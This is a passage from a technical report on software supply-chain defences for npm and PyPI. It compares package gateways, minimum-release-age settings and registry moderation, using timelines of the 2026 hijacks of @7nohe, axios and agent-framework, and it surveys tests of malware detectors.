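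The evidence for the security benefit is thin, although Powley writes that the benefit "has been easy to prove". The evidence consists of near misses, in which someone installed a harmless version of a package within hours of an attack on that package. In every case so far, the registry had already removed the malicious version. These cases show that staff use packages that attackers hijack, but not that the gateway stopped any malware.

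### Exceptions and urgent fixes

Any gateway that holds back new releases needs a way to let some through early, and the products differ in how much protection these exceptions remove. In Endor Labs' gateway, an exception skips every check, including the malware check. Administrators can limit it to one version, but otherwise it covers all future releases too. If someone exempted all versions of axios to get one fix, the gateway would let the next hijacked release through even after every malware list included it.

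StepSecurity's exemptions skip only the age limit, so a version known to be malicious stays blocked. StepSecurity recommends exempting an exact version so that the exemption doesn't cover later releases.

Dependencies make this harder, because a fix published this morning may need another package published this morning. Endor Labs and Chainguard, which supplies packages to companies, both require a separate exception for each package. An agent may discover these packages one at a time, when an install fails, and have to ask a human for an exception each time.

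JFrog can automatically exempt a new release from the age limit if it fixes a known vulnerability in the organisation's repositories, according to JFrog's *List of Available Conditions*, so the most urgent fixes don't need a waiver. Developers can also request waivers from the command line by giving a written reason, and a company can choose to approve these requests automatically. JFrog suggests automatic approval for "operational risks", the category that includes the age limit. That may be reasonable for developers, who at least have to stop and think before giving a reason. But an agent can write a plausible reason in a second, so an age limit with automatic waivers barely restricts agents.

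### An allow list or a scanner

If an agent requests a library that has been on npm for three years but is new to the company, Sonatype's system will normally have rated it already, so the agent gets it at once. Under Thinkst's internal rule, the agent has to wait for a person to approve it. Scanning delays newly published releases, while an allow list delays any package the company hasn't used before. Agents constantly request such packages because they choose from all those the model learned about in training, not just the ones the team usually uses.

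Dependencies add to the approval work. If the library needs 30 other packages and 20 are not on the list, someone has to approve those 20 and the library itself before the agent can continue. An unattended agent will stop there or write its own replacement, which may be worse than the library.

In exchange, the company doesn't have to rely on anyone detecting malware. The list blocks even a slopsquatted package that has been on npm for months without anyone reporting it, unless somebody approves it.

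That approval is only as reliable as the review behind it. Sonatype studied more than 4,300 malicious packages with imitative names and found that only 9% relied on misspelling alone. Most had names that looked like real add-ons or variants, often for popular tools such as React and ESLint. A reviewer who gets twenty requests a day from agents, each with a sensible explanation, could easily approve one of these. A careful reviewer would probably run a scanner on the package first, so the company would pay for both the review and the scanner.

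An allow list of package names also doesn't stop a hijacked release of a package already on it, and axios would be on almost every company's list. Listing exact versions would stop the hijacked release, but then the company has to approve every update. A company that uses an allow list therefore still needs an age limit or a scanner for new versions of the packages it has approved.

The list may be practical for agents that maintain an existing product, because most of the packages they need are already on it. It would constantly obstruct agents that build prototypes, and scanning with a short minimum release age seems better for them. Chainguard offers a middle option, serving packages from its own collection with an optional fallback to the public registries. It scans packages from those registries for malware and, by default, holds back new releases for seven days. An agent can then get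 an unfamiliar package without asking anyone if it passes both checks.

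## Holding back new releases: Aikido's Safe Chain and the hijacked packages of 2026

The age limits from Thinkst and Chainguard need a server. Safe Chain, a free, open-source wrapper from Aikido, applies an age limit on a single machine and combines it with a malware list. Whether waiting helps depends on how long malicious releases stay on the registry, which is well documented for several hijacks in 2025 and 2026.

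### What the package manager receives

Like Socket's wrapper, Safe Chain runs a local proxy between the package manager and the registry. The proxy checks every download, including transitive dependencies, against Aikido's malware list and blocks any package on it.

Safe Chain mostly applies the age limit by removing versions that are too new from the list npm receives, much as Sonatype's firewall can hide versions it would quarantine. The registry's response also includes which version is the latest, so Safe Chain presumably changes that too. On 28 August 2026, for example, an attacker published malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, an npm package that generates code for web requests. The highest was 3.0.4. If an agent had installed the package through Safe Chain that evening, npm would have received a list ending at 3.0.2, which was 17 days old, and installed that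 version without an error. A request for exactly 3.0.4 would have failed.

An install from a lock file may never request a package's list of versions, so Safe Chain keeps its own list of newly released packages and can block the download itself.

Safe Chain's default minimum package age has changed between versions. Aikido earlier described it as 24 hours, for npm packages only. In version 1.5.1, from May 2026, it is 48 hours and also covers PyPI, according to Aikido's repository. An old copy of Safe Chain may therefore apply no minimum age to Python packages. Version 1.5.1 works with npm, Yarn, pnpm and Bun for JavaScript, and with pip, uv, Poetry and pipx for Python.

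Users can change the limit in a configuration file, in an environment variable or with an option on the install command, and so can an agent that can run the command. Like the other wrappers, Safe Chain normally relies on shell aliases, which agents can miss. Its installer's `--ci` option, meant for build servers, puts small programs on the search path instead and seems the better choice for agents too.

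### The settings built into package managers

Most package managers can now enforce a minimum age for new releases without a wrapper. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) tracks these settings, and a Hacker News comment by postalcoder shows how to set several of them to seven days.

| Package manager | Setting | Value for seven days | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | `7` (days) | 11.10.0, February 2026 |
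| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | `10080` (minutes) | 10.16, September 2025 |
| Bun | `minimumReleaseAge` | `604800` (seconds) | 1.3, October 2025 |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | `"7 days"` | 0.9.17, December 2025 |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | a relative period of seven days | 26.1, April 2026 |

The units are easy to mix up. Copying npm's `7` into pnpm's configuration sets a limit of seven minutes, and copying it into Bun's sets a limit of seven seconds. In pnpm, the copied value also replaces the default of 24 hours, leaving the project less protected than if nothing had been set. npm's limit is off by default.

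npm, pnpm and uv let users exempt particular packages. pnpm's limit also covers transitive dependencies. npm's limit has a small cost in speed. The short package description that installers normally request doesn't include publication times, so the package manager has to download the full one, which can be several megabytes for a popular package.

These settings don't check releases against a malware list. They allow any release that is old enough and still in the registry, even if security companies have reported it as malware.

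### The timing rule

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious release at hour 0. The gateway has an age limit of A hours, its malware list includes the release after L hours, and the registry removes the release after T hours. An install t hours after publication gets the malicious release only if

A ≤ t < min(L, T)

A malicious release can be installed only if it is old enough to pass the age limit, is not yet on the list, and is still in the registry. If A is at least the smaller of L and T, no install can meet all these conditions, so the gateway stops them all.

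The @7nohe hijack has unusually exact times. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) gives most of them, and the entry in the public malware list, OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), gives the rest. All are in UTC:

- 20:00:43: the attacker publishes the first malicious version
- 20:18:44: Charlie Eriksen reports the malware publicly on the project's GitHub page
- 22:59:24: Amazon Inspector's first report of the malware
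- about 23:11: npm removes the malicious versions
- 23:14:33: OSV's list imports Amazon's report

So T was about 190 minutes, and L for the public list was about 194. The public list received the entry roughly three minutes after the malware had gone. The rule gives these results for the first malicious version:

| Gateway | When an install could get the malware |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 190 minutes after publication |
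| OSV's list only | 0 to 190 minutes |
| A list updated at the first public report | 0 to 18 minutes |
| Age limit of 2 hours, with OSV's list | 120 to 190 minutes |
| Age limit of 48 hours, with or without a list | Never |

Even direct access to Amazon's findings would have let a gateway block only the last 12 minutes or so.

The attacker also published the second batch of malicious versions, including 3.0.4, less than a minute after the first public report. An age limit applies to each release separately, so it covers every new version from the moment it is published, whereas a list of exact versions needs a new entry for each one.

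With a 48-hour limit, the malware list no longer has to include a malicious release before anyone installs it, only within two days. After that, the list matters for malware that the registry is slow to remove. Suppose a malicious release stays up for five days and is added to the list after 60 hours. The 48-hour limit alone would leave installs at risk for 72 hours, and adding the list would cut that to 12 hours.

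T can also differ from one machine to another. If a company's own server has stored a copy of the release, that copy remains after the public registry removes the release, so the list may be the only thing that stops it. L also includes any delay in getting the list to the machine. Safe Chain can read its list from a company's own mirror, and a mirror updated once a day could add almost a day to L.

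### Less than an hour on PyPI

On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) lists the upload times as 20:35 UTC for version 1.26.1 and 21:08 for 1.26.2. Like the @7nohe releases, both contained code that stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

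Both versions were gone from PyPI by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the danger at roughly 21:20. T was therefore between 45 and 55 minutes for the first version and less than half an hour for the second. Neither account gives a time of detection, so L is unknown, but it doesn't matter with an age limit. Any limit of an hour or more would have stopped both versions. Safe Chain's default was long enough, and pnpm's 24 hours would have been too if PyPI packages had gone through pnpm. With pip and uv, someone would have had to set a limit beforehand.

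npm's block on install scripts has no bearing on a Python package. A check on how the release was made might have worked. According to Read, 1.26.1 had no matching release in Microsoft's repository. The project normally publishes a source archive alongside the ready-built package, together with a new version of a companion package, and this time only the ready-built package appeared. Read infers that somebody may have built it outside the normal process and uploaded it directly, though the cause was still unconfirmed. A gateway that refuses releases without provenance would have stopped 1.26.1 if the earlier releases had provenance and this one lacked it.

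The package has about 41,000 downloads a week. If these were spread evenly, about 200 would have fallen within the period of exposure, some of them for older versions that projects had pinned. Read found that the service the attacker used to collect stolen data captured at most 50 requests. That is a small number for a well-known package, but each request could contain working cloud credentials.

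The case also shows that longer limits can block safe releases. The last safe version, 1.26.0, was only five days old at the time of the attack. Aikido told users to pin it, but a package manager with a seven-day limit would have refused it for two more days and chosen an older version.

### Valid provenance on a malicious release

The @7nohe releases would have passed a provenance check. The project used npm's trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a specific automated build process without a stored password or token. A flaw in the project's release process let an outsider start it and run their own code inside it, without stealing an account. The process then published the malicious versions, and the provenance record correctly listed it as their source.

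Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, writes that the provenance "only shows the job ran in that repo, not that the job was clean". Corgea (2026), another security company, also distinguishes a release's origin from the intent behind it. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on another compromised npm package with valid provenance from trusted publishing.

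A sudden loss of provenance is still a useful warning sign, as in the axios attack. But a valid provenance record is only weak evidence that a release is safe, so a gateway should still apply its age limit and malware scan to releases that have one.

Research on past attacks can make provenance look better than it is. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examines the evidence that registries offer about releases, using 41 malicious releases from 12 hijacks. It includes an attack only if a public report attributes it to stolen credentials or publishing tokens. That is a reasonable definition of a hijacked account, but it leaves out attacks like @7nohe, where provenance fails, so the results can't be applied to hijacks in general.

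Trusting a publisher's reputation has the same weakness. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before it automatically updates an extension, but skips the wait for extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. The agent-framework attack involved a Microsoft package, and so did an earlier attack in 2026 on durabletask, whose publishing token somebody had stolen. Extensions have their own registry and publishing rules, so the agent-framework attack doesn't show that VS Code's exemption is unsafe. Safe Chain lets users turn off the age limit for every npm package from one organisation, and its documentation uses Aikido's own packages as the example. The packages exempted this way are the ones users are least likely to suspect.

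Either an age limit or npm 12 would have stopped the @7nohe malware. SafeDep compared version 3.0.4 with the last clean version and found only two added files and a changed project description. The added code ran only during installation. Some of the malicious versions used a build file instead of an install script. SafeDep warns that turning off install scripts would not have stopped those versions, but npm 12 also blocks such build files unless the project has already approved the package.

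### How long malicious releases survive

Published times or durations are available for four hijacks from 2025 and 2026. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the figure for chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages that an attacker hijacked along with about a dozen others.

| Packages | Date | First public detection | Time on the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | Not given | About 2 hours |
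| axios | 31 March 2026 | After about 39 minutes | 174 minutes |
| @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen | 28 August 2026 | After 18 minutes | About 190 minutes |
| agent-framework | 17 November 2026 | Not given | 45 to 55 minutes |

The median of these four is about two and a half hours. The sample is tiny, and all four attacks are well documented partly because somebody noticed them quickly.

Larger collections mostly count how many attacks a given limit would have stopped. *package managers need to cool down* cites William Woodruff, who found that eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined had a window of less than a week. daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* reviews 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and counts an attack as preventable if the registry removed the release within seven days. Its author chose incidents that developers were likely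 to have heard of and says this isn't a controlled study.

GitHub appears to rely on the same review to defend a shorter wait. Its update bot, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before it proposes an ordinary update. GitHub says a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases in the 21 incidents. But the review would count a release that stayed up for five days as preventable, even though it would get past a three-day wait. Most of the examples GitHub names lasted only hours, so three days may well be enough for most attacks, though the review doesn't show how many that wait would miss.

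Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used a broader source, the malware records in GitHub's advisory database, and weighted them by npm downloads. Tassio recommended holding back new releases for eight days, with "little to no negative impact on developers". The abstract gives no sample size or median. AWS's *Gating packages on version age* recommends three to seven days.

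There still seems to be no median removal time for a large sample of hijacked releases, perhaps partly because registries delete the evidence. *A Difference Without a Distinction* had to reconstruct removal times from security advisories and accounts written after the attacks, and marks some values as inferred.

A median would also be the wrong number for choosing an age limit. If half of all hijacked releases disappear within two and a half hours, a limit of that length still lets the other half through. The slow cases matter most but are the hardest to count, because databases don't include malware that nobody has found yet. This omission makes every age limit look more effective than it is. A limit of two or three days seems easy to justify with evidence from well-known hijacks. The argument for seven or eight days depends on slower cases, for which the data are weaker.

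### Delaying urgent fixes

A project that delays installing new releases also delays security fixes. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, points out that update bots notice an outdated dependency only after a developer has pushed the code, and that the project keeps running the old version until somebody merges the update. A minimum age for releases adds days to this delay. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that linked outdated dependencies to greater security risk, but distinguishes a deliberate wait of a few days from the much longer delays caused by neglect.

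The usual response, as with the intermediary registries, is to exempt fixes from the delay. Dependabot skips its three-day wait for security updates and tells pnpm and Yarn to ignore their own age limits for that update. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its limit automatically if the version a project is using has a known vulnerability. Both exceptions rely on an existing security advisory, so an agent doesn't have to judge whether an update is urgent.

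Safe Chain lets users exempt a package from its age limit or change the limit for a single command. Lowering the limit also allows brand-new versions of every transitive dependency in that install. The malware list still applies in both cases. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a narrower method in which the user names the exact new version and the project's lock file records that choice.

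Waiting does little harm for most installs by agents, but it can do more when a new release fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting.

### If everyone waits

A common objection to age limits is that they work only because other people install the release first, so if everyone waited seven days, nobody would discover the malware until the eighth day.

Under the timing rule, this would be true if people discovered malicious releases only because they harmed someone. Suppose the registry removes such a release three hours after the first installs. If everybody waits A hours, T becomes A + 3, and installs are still at risk for three hours, only later. But if researchers and automated scanners find the malware by inspecting the release, they can start at publication, and T doesn't depend on how long users wait.

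Security companies scan new releases as they appear, which answers the objection. The quick detections of the @7nohe and axios malware support this, although both packages are popular enough that a victim could have noticed a problem within minutes. But systems such as StepSecurity's and Sonatype's examine new releases without waiting for a victim, and npm now runs its malware scan before publication, as OpenSourceMalware describes.

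Some malware probably comes to light only when a program misbehaves on a user's machine, and those discoveries would be delayed if everyone waited to install new releases. That is unlikely to happen soon, since npm's limit is off by default and many people will always want the newest version. Debian, a version of Linux, has long divided its users in a similar way. New packages go first to users of its "unstable" edition, who accept more risk, and normally move to the "testing" edition after two to ten days, so everyone else benefits from what the first users find.

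### Malware that nobody notices

An age limit does not stop malware that stays undetected for longer than the limit. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages published since August 2023. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. People could install it for more than three and a half years, and even Thinkst's ten-day limit would have removed less than 1% of that period.

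The packages in both cases had far fewer downloads than the hijacked ones. The packages in that attack, including chalk and debug, together have over 2 billion downloads a week. Many more people and scanners look at packages that popular, and the real maintainers may notice a release they didn't make. Age limits therefore protect better against attacks on widely used packages than against malware in obscure ones, such as slopsquatted packages.

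GitHub warns that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A wait can still help in the last case. The @7nohe attacker misused the project's own build process, but people recognised the malware so quickly that a four-hour age limit would have stopped every install. How well an age limit works depends less on how malware gets into a release than on how soon somebody reads the code and recognises it. If the code does nothing suspicious in its first days, recognising it in time depends on scanners that can identify what it would do later.

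## npm and PyPI: moderation by the registry

An age limit works only if somebody, usually the registry, removes the malware before the limit runs out. PyPI belongs to a non-profit foundation that has very few staff and relies on outsiders to find malware. npm belongs to GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, which scans every release itself.

### PyPI's scanning pilot

PyPI has tried scanning too. In February 2020, it added a system for checking uploads as part of a pilot that the Python Software Foundation oversaw. The only check that went into use searched `setup.py`, a file whose code can run during installation, for four kinds of suspicious pattern. The administrators switched it off two years later.

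For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic researcher about what had gone wrong with PyPI's malware check. The check produced so many false positives that the PyPI interviewees considered it nearly worthless. An administrator was willing to give malware reports about 20 minutes a week, and each alert took about a minute to review. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, so reviewing real malware alone used up that time.

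Vu and colleagues also ran the check on 168 known malicious packages and 986 randomly chosen ordinary ones. It flagged 58.9% of the malicious packages and 14.9% of the ordinary ones. PyPI had about 20,000 new releases a week at the time, so a 14.9% alert rate would have given the administrators about 3,000 alerts a week. Reading them would have taken about 50 hours, and an administrator had 20 minutes for the task.

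The administrators wanted a false-positive rate of at most 0.001%, and even lower for a check that blocks publication. At 20,000 releases a week, 0.001% is one false alert every five weeks. They also rejected 0.01%, which would have taken about two minutes of their time a week, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the demand. They may also have been thinking of other burdens, since nobody wanted to review alerts in the middle of the night, and a check that blocks releases needs people to handle appeals.

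The administrators were much less strict about recall. Many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from automated copies, so they mainly wanted to clear away frequent, low-effort attacks. Three interviews are a small sample, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware. Researchers have since tuned a PyPI detector to the same time budget.

### Reports, quarantine and removal

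The interviewees said another arrangement already worked, in which security companies and independent researchers scanned PyPI with their own tools, filtered out the false alarms and reported the rest. In return, they could publicise their findings.

*MalGuard* (2025) shows how much work outside researchers can save the registry. It scanned 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks and flagged 144. The researchers confirmed by hand that 113 of these were malicious and reported them to PyPI, which removed 109. The 31 false positives were mostly harmless test projects. The false-positive rate, about 0.05%, was roughly 50 times what PyPI's administrators would accept, but the researchers, rather than the administrators, had to read the extra alerts.

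Ordinary users can also report malware. PyPI added a button for this to each project's page, visible only to logged-in users so that PyPI can trace abuse (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024).

Until August 2024, a PyPI administrator who received a credible report could do little except delete the whole project, which is very hard to undo. Administrators can now also quarantine a project. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), quarantine hides the project from installers and stops its owner from changing it, and an administrator can later restore or delete it. By the end of December, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, after its owner fixed a breach of the rules on obfuscated code. Administrators chose these projects by hand, so the single restoration is little evidence of how often an automatic quarantine would be wrong.

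In that design, quarantine applies to a whole project, so if an attacker hijacks one release of an established package, people can't install the safe versions either. PyPI accepted this because such cases were rare. A team's builds could therefore fail until an administrator restores the project, even if its agent installs a pinned, safe version.

In 2024, PyPI planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports, for instance from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one other user. A system of this kind was working by March 2026, though its exact rule may differ from the 2024 proposal. That month, attackers published malicious versions of two established Python packages, litellm and telnyx. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine of telnyx, while 13 user reports sped up the review of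 litellm.

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The automatic quarantine was the slower of the two, presumably because it had to wait for enough reports. Automation removes the wait for an administrator to respond, which matters most at night and at weekends, but somebody still has to find the malware first. Users downloaded the malicious litellm versions over 119,000 times before the quarantine.

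In April 2026, PyPI was receiving 700 to 800 new projects a day, about twice the 2025 average. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, and that one full-time employee, helped by volunteers, closed 66% within four hours and 92% within a day. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) says most responses took less than about eight hours. These times start when a report arrives, so the malware was available for longer. The malicious axios release, by comparison, was on npm for less than four hours.

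Removing a malicious package doesn't stop its author from publishing it again. Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* describes an attacker whose script opened a new account and republished the same malware, usually within an hour of each removal. The script stopped working only when PyPI suspended new account registration, which also kept out legitimate new users.

In July 2026 PyPI also stopped publishers from adding files to a release more than 14 days after it came out (*PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*). Before that, someone with a stolen credential could have put malware into a version that users had trusted for years, a risk that removals can't easily address. Discussion of the limit had stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new versions of Python, but resumed after the litellm and telnyx attacks.

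### What npm has changed

The Shai-Hulud malware spread in late 2025 by stealing credentials from one package's developers and using them to infect other packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that, in response, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. Most of GitHub's later changes make it harder to publish with stolen credentials. GitHub summarised many of these changes in July 2026, and the table also includes earlier and later ones.

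| Date | Change at npm | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Newer access tokens expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most; GitHub phases out the older, longer-lived type | A stolen token stops working sooner |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can turn on staged publishing, so that a person has to approve each release with two-factor authentication | A compromised build system can't publish alone |
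| June 2026 | A high-impact account becomes read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code | The real owner has time to recover it |
| July 2026 | npm 12 blocks install scripts by default | Malware can't run as soon as it arrives |
| July 2026 | npm scans releases before anyone can install them | Some malware never reaches users |
| September 2026 | Trusted-publishing configurations only stage releases unless a maintainer also allows direct publishing | More releases wait for a person's approval |
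| October 2026 | Unused trusted-publishing configurations expire after 48 hours | Old permissions don't remain open |

Socket describes the token limits in its account of the change. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set mid-November 2025 as the date for revoking the older tokens.

The 72-hour rule might have stopped the axios attack, since the email address of the maintainer's account had changed shortly before the malicious release. It would not have helped with the @7nohe package, because the attacker used the project's own build process and didn't need the account. Staged publishing could have helped there, since a maintainer would have had to approve the releases, which nobody on the project had planned. But staged publishing is optional, and it does little for a maintainer who routinely approves releases without checking them.

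### The scan before publication

npm now scans packages before publication, so older accounts that say it does not are out of date. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced this on 28 July. After the scan, npm publishes the release, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The wait is typically about five minutes, but can be 15 minutes or more at busy times or for large packages. On 3 September, GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) confirmed that the scan comes before a release becomes available, and added that maintainers can't approve a staged release until the scan has finished.

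npm was already scanning every version, but after publication. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that npm received over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious, and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. It explained that a false-positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. Even at 0.01%, the rate PyPI's administrators had rejected, npm would wrongly stop about three a day.

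OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but argues that it contradicts npm's apparent view in April that automating the decision to block was too risky. According to the article, npm must have automated that decision, because no team could review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes each. The contradiction is less clear than the article suggests, since five minutes is the normal delay and npm can hold a doubtful release for as long as a person needs to review it. Some outright blocks are probably automatic, but GitHub has not said how many.

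GitHub also expects false positives, such as security testing tools that a scanner mistakes for malware. Maintainers of these tools can now declare such "dual-use" content and include a file that explains it. The declaration doesn't guarantee publication, and later versions must keep it. OpenSourceMalware objects that only honest authors will make the declaration, which is probably true, but it still gives reviewers some context for a package that would otherwise look suspicious.

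Neither of GitHub's announcements gives the scan's recall or false-positive rate. OpenSourceMalware predicts that the scan will catch crude malware and copies of known attacks but miss more careful ones, because five minutes leaves little time to run a package and observe it. The @7nohe attack, a month after the announcement, supports this prediction. People could install the malicious versions for about three hours, so the scan missed them if it covered every package by then.

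### The flaw in trusted publishing

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing, which the @7nohe project used. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which code repository's build process may publish a package, but npm had identified these repositories in an unsafe way.

npm identified a repository only by name until the repository had published its first release of the package. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a GitHub repository that npm still trusted, a stranger could sometimes take over the old name and gain the right to publish. In The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, compares this to a lock that checks the address instead of who owns the house.

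Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). That averages several hundred monthly downloads per package, so most were probably obscure, but a more important package could have depended on one of them. A malicious release would have had a valid provenance record, though the record would have named the attacker's repository. A gateway that checks only whether a record exists would have accepted the release.

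Under GitHub's fix, a new trusted-publishing configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. The first release then ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub said this limits the risk when a name changes owner. It announced the fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem on 6 June. Bloom says GitHub confirmed the problem within three days but stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages.

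Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether the new protection also covers configurations that had already published a release. Those may have been safe anyway, because Bloom describes the flaw as affecting repositories that had never published one. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

Bloom's own data on dozens of organisations also suggest how often agents rely on the registry's moderation. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and almost 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed to hijacking, but does not say that the package contained malware.

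### Registry and gateway compared

A registry and a gateway can look at the same suspicious release and reasonably reach different decisions.

| | Registry | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Everyone who installs the package after the registry acts | Only the machines that use the gateway |
| What a wrong refusal costs | Nobody can get the release, and its author may face action against the account | One organisation waits, uses an older version or makes an exception |
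| How much evidence it needs | Near certainty, often with a person's confirmation | As little as a recent publication date |
| How fast it can act | Minutes if npm's scan detects the malware, often hours if someone has to report it | At once with an age limit, otherwise as fast as its malware list or scanner |
| Who can appeal | The publisher | The user, to the organisation's own administrators |

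The difference in evidence follows from the costs. Let p be the probability that a release is malicious, H the harm of allowing it if it is, and C the cost of refusing it if it is harmless. Refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + H)

If H is 99 times C, a suspicion slightly above 1% justifies a refusal. A registry has far more users than a gateway, but that increases both H and C, so the number of users alone doesn't explain why registries are more cautious about refusing packages. They are more cautious mainly because their refusals disrupt each user more. A gateway can offer last week's version, and anyone who needs the new one can ask for an exception. When a registry blocks a release, nobody can make an exception, and the author's own work may stop.

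A gateway can block many harmless releases without causing much trouble. Nearly all the releases that Endor Labs' age limit held back were probably harmless, but an older version usually worked just as well. If npm itself held back every new release for a day, it would delay urgent fixes for everyone.

Publishers can appeal more effectively to the registry, while users are better off appealing to the gateway. npm may notify the publisher of a blocked package and offer an appeal, though it gives no deadline for an answer. PyPI's administrators have contacted more than 20 owners about obfuscated code and explained how to fix it. A gateway usually has no contact with publishers. When a false report put FastAPI on the public malware list in May, FastAPI's maintainers had no practical way to appeal to every company whose gateway might have blocked it, so they depended on the report being withdrawn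 from the list.

GitHub, which moderates npm, now also offers a gateway for npm packages, released as a preview to its large business customers in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026), the gateway can block known malware, serious vulnerabilities, releases that have lost their provenance and releases that have gained an install script. It also holds back new releases for one day by default, so a release that npm makes public after a five-minute scan can still be unavailable to these customers until the next day. A GitHub manager told Zorz (2026), in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, that customers can choose their own waiting period. Their administrators decide on exceptions.

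### Why each needs the other

Most gateways get much of their protection from the registries. Age limits rely on registries removing malicious packages, and gateways can also use information the registries publish or share. npm's security team supplies malware findings directly to the GitHub Advisory Database, which GitHub's gateway checks. As PyPI explains, it publishes each project's status, including quarantine, in the index that installers read, so a gateway can look it up without waiting for a malware list to be updated.

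Even when a registry correctly identifies a malicious package, a company can get a false alarm if one of its private packages has the same name. GitHub paused its malware alerts in 2022 because of this problem. It restored them in March 2026 with settings to reduce these false alarms, but warns in *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) that they can still occur. A gateway that looks up packages by name alone can raise the same false alarms.

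Registries, in turn, rely on the companies that sell gateways. PyPI's quarantine starts with outside reports, many of them from security companies that scan the registry to protect their customers and advertise their products. PyPI doesn't pay for this work, but it needs the companies to keep reporting what they find. A company that kept its findings to itself could protect its paying customers while everyone else went on installing the malware.

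Registries and security companies share malware lists, so a mistake in one list can spread to others. PyPI's proposed rule of two trusted reports protects against one company's mistake only if the reporters reached their conclusions independently. Two companies that copied the same false entry from a shared list could meet the threshold without either having read the package.

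## Eleven npm detectors tested on the same packages

Somebody has to recognise a release as malicious before it can go on a malware list. npm and PyPI publish tens of thousands of releases a day, so automated scanners almost always check them first.

For years it was hard to say how good these scanners were, because each research team tested its own detector on its own malware collection. Results can vary widely between tests, even for the same scanner. In *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Microsoft's free scanner OSSGadget found 52% of the npm malware with a precision of 64%. In a newer test, OSSGadget found 92% with a precision of 50%. The two tests used different packages, and the 2024 test counted a package as malicious only if OSSGadget's severity and confidence ratings were both above medium.

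In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Wenbo Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors on the same packages with default settings. Some detectors have several versions, so the study covered 16 variants.

### The test packages

Malware is hard to collect because registries delete it. Guo and colleagues started with five research collections. They then took the names of other malicious releases from OSV and Snyk and looked for copies on mirrors, which are servers that copy the registry and often keep what it deletes. They found 4,547 releases this way.

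Of the 9,551 releases collected, 262 were duplicates and 1,502 were the empty placeholders that npm leaves after a removal. Three experts reviewed the other 7,787 and kept a release only if at least two of them saw a recognisable malicious action. They excluded 1,367 releases that research collections and public databases had listed as malware, because some of the labels were wrong and others were out of date. That is almost 18% of the releases reviewed, a high rate for anyone whose gateway blocks everything on a list, although a list compiled today may be cleaner than these older sources.

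All three experts agreed on 97.4% of the releases. The review took about 287 hours of expert time, or around 44 seconds per expert for each release. They could work this fast because they used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find suspicious lines and judged only those, instead of reading whole packages.

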